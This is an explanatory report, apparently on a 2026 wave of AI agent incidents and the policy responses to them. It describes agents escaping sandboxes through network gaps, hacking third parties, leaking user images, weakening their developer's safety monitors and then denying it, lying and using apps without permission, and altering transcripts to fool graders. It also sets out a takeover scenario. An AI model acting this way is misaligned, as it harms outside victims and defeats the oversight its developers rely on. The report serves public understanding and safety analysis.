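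Further tests confirmed the suspicion. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical. The company released GPT-6 Astra in September after strengthening its protections.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself. OpenAI wants the new version to connect its safeguards across training and release, which makes sense because the attack came from a research model that it never meant to release.

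### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

OpenAI called its August measures "pacing". Employees of AI laboratories had already used the word in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement they published on July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. More than 1,300 of them signed it, according to SmarterX. Fortune describes a letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development, and interprets those countries as the United States and China.

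The case for coordination is that a company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful rivals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters at a briefing on the August pause that companies and governments would need ways to coordinate "this sort of pacing", and that work on them should begin now.

OpenAI's two-week pause was much less than this because it applied to only one company. Four days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to sell shares to the public.

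By September 2, Anthropic had also paused some of its own training, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Later that month, the heads of both companies were calling for a slowdown, but there was still no agreement requiring either company to slow down.

### Another escape on September 20

On September 20, an internal OpenAI research model was working on an information-search task in an environment without internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of a basic network service and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, noted that this was the first unauthorized internet access OpenAI had reported since it announced its security improvements on August 18.

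Asking a chatbot for help is far less serious than breaking into a company, but any agent in that environment could have used the same gap, including one with a more harmful plan.

OpenAI's emergency procedures only partly worked during the incident. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

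If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. They still responded faster than on July 19, when more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. Detection had improved more than the response, and an alert within minutes achieves little if the agent keeps running after someone has seen it.

OpenAI published its report on September 25, five days after the escape. It had taken 83 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. Kahn cautioned that the report might not cover everything that had gone wrong that weekend. Transluce had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, and OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about it.

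### The second pause and training offline

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its second pause within hours of disclosing its agents' activity on US government websites on September 25. AP's timeline dates the announcement to the following day. OpenAI's incident report connects the pause to the September 20 escape, although the order of events made the activity on government websites look like the reason.

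This pause was broader than the one in August, covering training, evaluations and running the most capable models with tools. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, wrote that all use of those models "remains stopped until we have hardened our systems further". His wording suggests the stop began before the announcement. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new training run with improved alignment training.

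OpenAI said it would restart only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. It resumed on October 23, four weeks after the announcement. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the restart included reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its most advanced models.

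During the pause, OpenAI used a large amount of computing power to have its own agents attack the training environment. After July, it had closed many of the connections that models might use to get online, but had kept some services for measurement, activity logging and identity checks. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, each of which gave them limited internet access. *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives this account, citing Bloomberg and OpenAI's blog post.

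OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups the findings into escaping from strengthened virtual machines, finding new paths to the internet, and communicating between tasks that should have been isolated. Agents had done all three in July. OpenAI says it has installed fixes, tightened its network limits and told its suppliers. It is much better for a company to find such weaknesses itself, but the results show that OpenAI's August description of the defenses was too optimistic.

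OpenAI is training its most advanced models without internet access, which it concluded was the responsible course given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. It plans to keep them offline during training until it judges its safeguards strong enough to stop unreleased models from taking unauthorized actions online.

This is stricter than any measure OpenAI took in the summer, and it would protect outside websites from agents like the ones that searched for medical and school statistics. It does less to change what the models are inclined to do. Customers use the finished models on the live internet, so a model with a habit of getting around restrictions could still cause harm after release, even if it couldn't act on that habit online during training.

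### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, while training was paused, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and expected the new version to be much better at working without human help.

OpenAI's researchers had found that the model did not reliably follow instructions, tried to deceive the researchers, and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, including using apps without permission. Gangwar (2026) describes these findings in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. The findings came from internal tests, and the coverage mentions no harm to anyone outside OpenAI.

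OpenAI said the model had made leaps in completing tasks, but that the company had to weigh this against the unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called the company's standard for safety and alignment "an extremely high bar", Ortutay reports.

The August delay to Astra concerned what the model could do if someone misused it or it escaped, and OpenAI could respond by strengthening the protections around it. GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was how it tended to behave during ordinary work, which outside protections do less to fix. For example, a user who has given an agent access to an email account needs the agent itself to respect the limits of the job.

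Ortutay calls the decision a delay, while the Journal reported that OpenAI had canceled the launch. "Canceled" seems more accurate, because GPT-6.1 Astra appears never to have gone on sale and OpenAI's public model is now GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 is a corrected version of the withheld model or came from a separate training run, so its release doesn't show that OpenAI has solved the problems its researchers found.

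### OpenAI's list of cases

In September OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misbehavior by its models. It had shared six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior by then, and by October 16 it had published 19 cases, most from May or June.

In some cases, agents got into systems that should have kept them out. In others, they used access that somebody had left exposed, such as developer keys they found online and used to reach Census Bureau data. Agents also published information that should have stayed private. One internal model, trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task, put a researcher's access token for the code-sharing site GitHub in a public repository. Agents also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, according to a September 25 Fortune headline.

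They vary just as much in severity. At the mild end, agents copied freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Forlini reported in Fortune that OpenAI rated two of the four cases it added on October 16 "critical". That rating describes how serious an incident was and is separate from the Critical level of hacking ability that OpenAI assigned to Astra. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in late September that the attack on Hugging Face was still the most severe event the company had seen.

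The leaked images deserve more attention than they usually get alongside the intrusions. OpenAI has repeatedly said that the Hugging Face attack did not affect its customers' data, and that seems to be true, but the leaked images were private pictures that people had shared with ChatGPT. Those people had no part in any hacking test, and research agents should have had no opportunity to put their pictures online.

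The concentration of incidents in May and June is weak evidence that OpenAI had largely fixed the problem by August, because the company was still reviewing past runs and had taken months to find some of the incidents. Cases from August and September could appear on the list later. The September 20 escape shows that the behavior continued, and OpenAI learned of that one quickly because a monitor caught it.

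### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which an agent took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign", meaning the agents were too persistent in carrying out their instructions. On this reading, an agent treats a monitor like any other obstacle to finishing its job. But the company admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

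Over-persistence is a plausible reason for the first step, since agents in many of the earlier cases also pushed past obstacles. It explains the denial less well, because an agent that believed it had permission would have had no need to hide what it had done. But language models sometimes give inaccurate accounts of their actions for no evident purpose, so the denial doesn't prove a cover-up.

These cases are more worrying than their apparent lack of damage suggests. In August, OpenAI took some comfort that the July agents had mostly tried to fool automated graders. It found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers, and none of the attempts it observed to alter records had affected the logs its monitors read. But the October agents interfered with the monitoring itself, which OpenAI needs to detect other kinds of misbehavior.

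Three days later, OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models. Cutting off internet access limits the harm an unmonitored agent can do to outsiders, but it doesn't explain why an agent would weaken the monitoring.

### Restraint or publicity

Those who see restraint in OpenAI's actions can point out that it delayed its largest training run, accepted a permanent overhead on its computing power and gave up a product launch that was only weeks away. OpenAI reports "great cost" but gives no figure. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing alone for its investigation of the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. According to the technology site tbreak, the analyst Zvi Mowshowitz said he was "very happy to see this" when OpenAI announced the August pause, but added that the details and follow-through would matter.

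In the same article, Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy center at the University of Cambridge, called the announcement "the case for safety by press release". She asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight.

Marcus Hutchins, a security expert and hacker, had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's first statement in July. He told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that it was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A company that sells AI may gain from a story about how powerful its models are, even one about a crime. Executives at other AI companies were asking for details of the attack by July 24. OpenAI promised a technical report that day without saying when it would appear (Fortune, 2026), and the report took almost five more weeks.

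The second escape gave critics a stronger argument, which was about OpenAI's competence rather than its motives. Rosenquist (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI*, wrote that technical brilliance is no substitute for experience and leadership in cybersecurity. Many of the measures OpenAI introduced in August were standard practice, such as giving each system only the access it needs and separating networks. The company's technical report calls these "core security fundamentals". OpenAI already had good reason to apply them more strictly in late May, when a team saw the first warning signs.

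Critics are right that the steps came late, but their charge that the steps were mainly for show fits the summer pause better than the September measures. In August, OpenAI announced a short, limited pause after it had ended, while preparing to launch a major model. In September, it stopped a wider range of work, said so while the stop was still in force, and held back a model more capable than the one it was selling. If OpenAI had cared only about appearances, it could have kept quiet about GPT-6.1 Astra's test results, since nobody outside the company had found the problem.

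But OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them. OpenAI says an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board are overseeing its repairs. Outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike helped check its account of the July attack, which is different from deciding whether training is safe to resume. If OpenAI had restarted in October with the same weaknesses it had in August, the public would probably have found out only after another agent got online.

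## How lawmakers and governments responded

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and restart training. On July 23, 2026, two days after the company admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system.

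### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require large AI developers to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. Developers would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of them. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

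The bill applies to AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company would have to report four kinds of incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage.
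- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions without permission and subverting a monitor.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws, and the bill's definition requires that this be done in a controlled environment. The bill does not define structured testing.

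DHS could order a slowdown or shutdown only after determining that one of the listed incidents had occurred, and its response would have to be proportionate. A company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill exempts nonpublic information in the reports from freedom-of-information laws, so a company could comply fully without the public ever hearing about an incident.

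Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, so he will have more influence over the agenda if he has to reintroduce it.

### Whether companies would have had to report the 2026 incidents

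The sponsors presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the attack and Anthropic's most capable models, and says the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". But the draft on Lieu's website is date-stamped July 13, the day Hugging Face cut off the agents and eight days before OpenAI said they were its own.

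This may explain why the text fits the attack so poorly. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, so the exception for structured testing would probably have applied. DHS could argue that the attack was no longer red-teaming because the test stopped being "controlled" once the agents got out. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which doesn't have to be controlled. Without the exception, the loss-of-control clause would probably have covered the attack, since the agents created their own administrator accounts and broke into a company nobody had told them to attack.

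The same exception would probably cover Anthropic's four break-ins, which all happened during capture-the-flag exercises. It would also cover Google's. A reporting deadline might have made the most difference in Google's case, because the company stayed silent for about seven weeks.

The Medicare breach is harder to classify. CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) describes the agent, which was researching spending on medicines, as a prototype that bypassed safeguards during training. Training isn't testing in the ordinary sense, so the exception might not apply. The bill would then cover the breach only if it counted as loss of control, because the breach killed nobody and caused no damage on the scale the bill requires. OpenAI could argue that the agent was pursuing its assigned goal, though by means nobody had intended.

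It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast reads it as applying only to systems offered to others. However, that condition appears in the definition of a covered company, while the definition of a covered system mentions only computing cost. A company that qualifies because of its public models might therefore also have to report incidents involving its internal models.

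| Case | Reportable under the bill? | Clause that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Probably not | Exception for structured testing, (g)(5) |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Probably not | Exception for structured testing, (g)(5) |
| Medicare breach | Unclear | Definition of loss of control, (g)(7), if the bill covers unreleased models |

If the bill had required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, the 15-day reporting period would have started by August 12, because OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by then. The report would have been due by August 27, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But OpenAI would have sent the report to DHS, and the bill does not require anyone to tell the victim.

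The bill better fits the two cases from October in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out routine instructions, because it lists subverting a monitor as an example of loss of control. OpenAI might therefore have had to report those cases, which had no known outside victim, but not the break-in at Hugging Face.

Some exception for red-teaming is justified because the tests are meant to provoke bad behavior, and a company that had to report every instance might test less. Congress could keep the exception but close the gap by not applying it when a model affects a system whose owner has not agreed to the test.

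CISA probably could not make this change itself. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. But the clause that lets it update definitions mentions only companies and systems.

On August 6 Lieu argued that the bill had to pass in 2026 because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all confirmed such hacks, but all the hacks had happened during tests.

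### Objections to the bill

In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, Charles (2026) described the bill as letting the government shut down AI technology "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, since DHS would first have to find that a listed incident had occurred and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. But the concern has some basis, because loss of control is a broad term and a company would have to switch off its product before any court reviewed the order.

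A shutdown would also affect customers who had done nothing wrong, including those who use the model to defend their own systems. Filters on commercial models had already hampered Hugging Face's investigators in July, and a shutdown order would go further by taking the model away from everyone.

DHS could choose a narrower measure, such as ordering a company to suspend one account or pattern of use. The bill directs it to consider disabling a single capability or moving customers to an earlier version. DHS must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules.

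Defenders could also run an open-weight model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did. A developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded, so defenders would still have this option after a shutdown order, but attackers would too.

Supporters dispute that the bill would slow the industry down. Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group The AI Policy Network, said in the sponsors' announcement that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He believes developers that can monitor and stop their agents will release products sooner and win more customers. OpenAI's experience gives this view some support, since the company stopped training its most capable models for about four weeks in the autumn partly because it could not contain them reliably.

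The ability to shut down a model would have helped on September 20, when OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed, but it would not have been enough in June, when OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents and decided they didn't need to.

### Other action in Washington

In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, the federal government took two AI models off the market without a kill switch law. The Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over their hacking abilities, according to Lieu's office, which called this an awkward use of the law.

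In the clearest executive response to the incidents, the White House ordered AI companies to report them. Axios linked the order to Anthropic's October disclosures. Coverage of the Kill Switch Act also mentions President Trump's executive order restricting state AI laws, but that order dates from December 2025, before the July 2026 attack.

Some of the legislation predates the attack. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) notes that Moran introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June. Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including incident reporting and outside audits. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published a revised outline on November 19 that would keep stricter state laws, but the new bill text had not appeared by late November.

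If Congress keeps the exception in the Kill Switch Act and also blocks the states from going further, companies might not have to tell any regulator about incidents during tests, like the one at Hugging Face. Lieu says he would reject a bill that stopped states from exceeding federal standards, and he is drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

### A senator's questions for Meta

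On August 7, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the model that had broken into another company during one of Irregular's tests. She asked for written answers by September 7 (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

Her questions cover most of what outsiders would need to judge the case. She asked for complete transcripts, including the model's chain of thought, and for the full instructions it had received. She also asked whether the task was solvable, whether anyone had been monitoring the test live, whether Meta had informed any federal agency, and whether Meta had rerun the model from earlier points in the test. Reruns of this kind later helped change Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents.

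Some of the letter's premises are doubtful. Blunt Rochester wrote that Meta had disclosed the model's name as Muse Spark 1.1, but the name came from news reports. She also wrote that the models had succeeded in "efforts" to get online from sealed test environments, but Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) had already attributed the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors.

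Senator Blunt Rochester called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure rules for evaluations. These would address the part of the problem that the Kill Switch Act leaves out, although her letter does not compel a company to answer.

### State attorneys general

A group of 15 states wrote to OpenAI in early August demanding an explanation of the attack. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight and transparency". The states also told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

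Alabama, one of the 15 states, then opened its own investigation. On August 24, Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena, a legal order to provide documents or answers (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The subpoena gives Alabama more power to get information than the states' letter did. OpenAI told reporters that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the relevant authorities. It published that report on August 26.

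Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws, according to State AG Report's *Alabama AG Marshall Launches Investigation into OpenAI Data Breach*. These laws don't fit the incident well, because the victim was another company and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never offered to consumers. Alabama might have a better case if it could show that OpenAI misled customers about the safety of the products it sells. Even without such a case, the subpoena could reveal facts that OpenAI left out of its reports, such as what staff did after seeing the message board in May.

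### Australia's planned rules

Australia's response is broader than the Kill Switch Act, but the government has not yet introduced its legislation. On November 10, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator and mandatory standards for companies that develop the most advanced models. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the standards would apply to any such company that wants to operate in Australia.

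Australia would require AI developers to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds that they would have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks. The regulator could impose significant penalties.

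Because the planned controls cover development, they could apply to an unreleased model like the one that entered the Medicare portal. Much will depend on the wording. "Rapidly" could mean within hours or within weeks, and the time could start when a model breaks in, when the company finds out, or when the company finishes checking.

The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported in September that new AI laws would start in 2027. But when Albanese announced the plan in November, the government had not set a date for introducing the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

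On the same day, the government released 18 recommendations from the review it had ordered after the Medicare breach, and accepted them all. They are more tentative than the prime minister's announcement. Under the third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government would only have to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. The reporting would include "misaligned behaviour" as well as hacking by agents, so it could cover far more than the Kill Switch Act's list. A regulator might then receive thousands of reports about trivial cases unless the law sets a threshold for severity.

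The review also raised the option of a "failure to prevent" offence. Under such laws, prosecutors usually don't have to prove that a company meant to cause a crime, only that it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent one. That would matter in a case like the Medicare breach, which OpenAI describes as unintentional.

The prime minister's department ran the review with several other agencies, including Services Australia, whose staff had taken more than a day to open OpenAI's email. The government has not released the findings, so the public can't see how critically these agencies judged their own response.

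### A channel between the United States and China

After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could help if an agent from one country broke into a system in the other and the victim mistook the break-in for a deliberate attack by a government. Hugging Face took about a week to learn who had attacked it.

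But governments can only warn each other about incidents they know about, and in the Medicare case OpenAI took weeks to tell even the country whose website its agent had entered.

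## What the cases have in common and where they differ

AP's timeline includes incidents as different as a false message in a police web form and a takeover of a company's servers. The table compares the cases on the points most relevant to AP's question about security and control. It lists Anthropic's four break-ins separately because the models behaved so differently. It leaves out the SEC and Census Bureau sites, where OpenAI's agents read public data.

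| Case | Barrier | Did the model know the target was real or off limits? | Did it stop? | Harm | Found by | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Broken | Often | A few agents refused | Source code, credentials and five datasets taken | Hugging Face | 5 days (10 to OpenAI's statement) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Missing | Knew it was real, assumed it was allowed | No | User data copied, an account deleted | Anthropic | Up to 4 months |
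| Claude Mythos 5 | Missing | Wrote that it was simulated | No | Harmful package on 15 systems, a database entered | Anthropic | Up to 4 months |
| Anthropic's internal model | Missing | Only near the end | Yes | Files copied from one machine | Anthropic | Up to 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Missing | Not known | Tried to abort | Settings changed, one person's data read | Anthropic | About 8 months |
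| Meta's model | Missing | Not known | Not known | One company's service broken into | Irregular | Not known |
| Gemini | Missing | No, according to Google | Yes, after getting in | Three companies entered, nothing taken | Irregular | About 4 months |
| Medicare portal | Broken | Websites had repeatedly blocked it | Not before getting in | Program files read, a test file written | OpenAI | 98 days |
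| Canadian archives | Attack apparently failed | Not known | Not known | None known | Transluce | 123 days |
| Philadelphia police | None | Not known | No | False tip, caught by a spam filter | Anthropic | 83 days |

Every missing barrier was in a test environment that Irregular built, and OpenAI's agents were responsible for both broken barriers. Because the models faced different obstacles, the table can't show whether one company's models are more inclined to break out than another's.

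### What the disclosure lags measure

The Hugging Face count starts on July 11, when agents first ran their own code on the company's servers. Hugging Face announced the attack five days later, and OpenAI admitted its part five days after that. The Medicare count starts on June 18, the American date of the breach, which makes it a day longer than if it used the Australian date. The Canadian count runs from the first attempt on May 28 to September 28, when Transluce told the government. No company has accepted responsibility for that attempt, so the 123 days can't be blamed on a company's slow announcement.

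The lag between an incident and its disclosure includes the time taken to find it and the time taken to tell the public. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another 11 to disclose it. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach within 55 days, but at least 43 more days passed before Australia's prime minister announced it. Google knew about its break-ins for about seven weeks before confirming them.

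Better monitoring would have done the most to shorten the lag in the Philadelphia case, while a reporting deadline would have helped more in the Google and Medicare cases. The shortest lag in the table was for an attack that the victim detected and announced before knowing who was responsible.

### The case that security failed

Google and Irregular attribute their incidents mainly to mistakes in how people set up the tests, and the industry critics in AP's timeline blame security lapses more generally. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also attributes Anthropic's cases to a misconfiguration rather than a model's decision to break out. In all these tests, a closed connection would have prevented the harm regardless of the model's beliefs or goals.

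The attack on Hugging Face also depended on ordinary weaknesses. OpenAI gave supposedly isolated agents a shared server that could reach the internet, left its monitors off and misjudged several warnings. Hugging Face users had left access tokens publicly visible. The site was also unusually exposed because it runs models and code from strangers, as the commentator Martin Alderson pointed out (quoted in Willison, 2026).

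The agents were not very stealthy. Most of what they tried failed, and thousands of failed attempts give defenders many chances to notice an intruder. But Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* points out that the agents needed only a few successes to do damage.

In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objected that the attack happened during an exercise with the usual guardrails switched off. He considered it an upper bound on how badly things could go, but also thought such models put serious pressure on cybersecurity.

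Anthropic's September assessment offers some support for this argument. Anthropic ran the hacking filters from its public models on the transcripts of its first three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. The test instructions described an attack, which was enough to trigger the filters. But when Anthropic ran the filters on only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet.

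Anthropic also tried a classifier from its coding product that checks each action before it runs. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, because that model's actions looked like a normal hacking exercise. So the safeguards on public products help, but unevenly. A filter for hacking also wouldn't have caught the false police tip.

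This reading is based on the sound engineering principle that a well-designed network should stay safe even when something inside it misbehaves, whether that is a careless employee, a virus or an AI agent. On this view, companies can fix the network without first understanding a model's motives, and they already know how to do much of the work.

### The case that the models were misaligned

Either a closed network or a model that respected the limits it had recognized would have prevented most of the harm. This is why researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt support this reading by quoting the agents. Anthropic adopted much of this reading in September, when it wrote that Claude should behave appropriately even when other layers of protection fail.

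At Hugging Face, agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and often that it was unethical, and most of them joined anyway. They also tampered with the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data showed clear interest in altering their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, some recorded commands differed from the ones the agent had run.

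All the alterations they found were small tests meant to fool the automated scorer, not people, and the agents did not change their written reasoning. But human investigators read the same transcripts, and security staff depend on records that a misaligned agent may want to change. This weakens the argument that security can ignore a model's motives.

Mythos 5's case depends less on what the model admitted at the time. Anthropic paused copies of the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after deciding to publish its harmful package, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. That share had fallen to near zero by the time it published, although the internet had been real throughout. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, the model withdrew its admission 56% of the time and stopped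 or scaled back only 7% of the time.

Even the model that stopped on its own did not reason well. While checking at length whether the internet was real, Anthropic's internal model read 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system. A separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece put the figure at 66%. In 225 of 300 answers to a later question, the model said it would not proceed against a target it knew to be real. In 210 of those, it carried on with its task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

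Marcus's point about switched-off guardrails doesn't explain why the models behaved this way. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra said she thought impossible tasks were a clearer cause than the tests' hacking theme. She said the investigators had found no particular evidence that the theme mattered, and that an OpenAI agent had also broken out of its environment to cheat on a biology task in which a tool was missing. She acknowledged that her team couldn't test her explanation because it had no access to the main model.

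### Which cases support which reading

The Google case fits the security reading best, if Google's description is accurate, because Gemini mistook its targets and stopped once it recognized them. The Claude Opus 4.6 case also fits fairly well, because the model kept trying to end its task, though it broke into a third party's machine between attempts.

The Hugging Face, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 cases are the best evidence of misalignment. The Medicare breach belongs with them because the agent hadn't been assigned to hack anything and treated each refusal as a problem to solve. The public evidence isn't enough to settle the Meta and Canadian cases, since no outsider has seen what the models wrote. The Philadelphia case doesn't fit either reading well.

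Harmful actions alone don't establish that a model is misaligned. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that the model may have had a benign reason for them, and that researchers who looked closely at worrying behavior have mostly found one. It calls for "model forensics", the systematic investigation of why a model acted as it did.

In the 2026 cases, closer examination made the models look worse. Anthropic and OpenAI moved away from their first, more benign explanations as they investigated. Google has kept its original explanation, but it has not published comparable experiments.

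Companies have reasons to prefer either account. A company can blame a configuration error on a contractor, and a story about a dangerously capable model may work as advertising. This is a reason to give experiments and transcripts more weight than a company's description of its own incident.

### Whether any agent had an agenda of its own

None of the cases clearly shows an AI pursuing its own agenda. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in the break-ins involving its models. The Medicare agent was apparently still looking for spending figures. Even the agents that took over Hugging Face's servers were mostly trying to get a passing score.

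Cotra told the podcast that the Hugging Face agents often sought better internet access or more information because it might be useful later, with no specific plan for using it. Such aims can start as steps toward a task and then take up most of an agent's effort. The agents' projects also ran for days, and she thought some would have taken weeks to finish. A year earlier, a typical cheating model edited a test file and finished within minutes.

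Some agents put the group ahead of their own scores. One with a large remaining budget agreed to a risky experiment that could inform only the others, since it had to submit its answer and finish before the experiment produced any results. It believed it had little to lose because it had already lost its chance to pass, and wrote that its own "utility may be already near zero". Another agent, which had started this line of experiments, backed out of a riskier version when its own run was nearly over because the risk to its score seemed too high.

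These agents weighed the group's benefit against their own chances, which a committed conspirator would not do. Cotra said that they barely thought about humans, whether to warn them or to deceive them, except when a person's check was directly in the way. An agent plotting against its developers would need to think about them much more.

### Cotra's assessment and the replies

Cotra nevertheless considers the attack a severe warning. She wrote in a post after the investigation that the attack felt more than 50% of the way from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She based this on the number of agents, their cooperation, the length of their projects and their efforts to hide what they had done.

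She later explained the steps she had in mind. Agents would set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, disable the systems meant to find it, and influence the training of later models. They would gain control over the wider world only after companies and governments had come to depend on those models. She expected leading agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, by the end of February 2027, but she did not predict a takeover by then.

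Platformer reported that Cotra's post contributed to a debate about whether METR's findings should push lawmakers to work faster on ways to slow AI development. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* also warns that future harms could be far more serious. Some of Cotra's readers were less convinced. One thought "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, since communicating, hiding information or influencing its evaluator may help a system that is trying very hard to finish a task.

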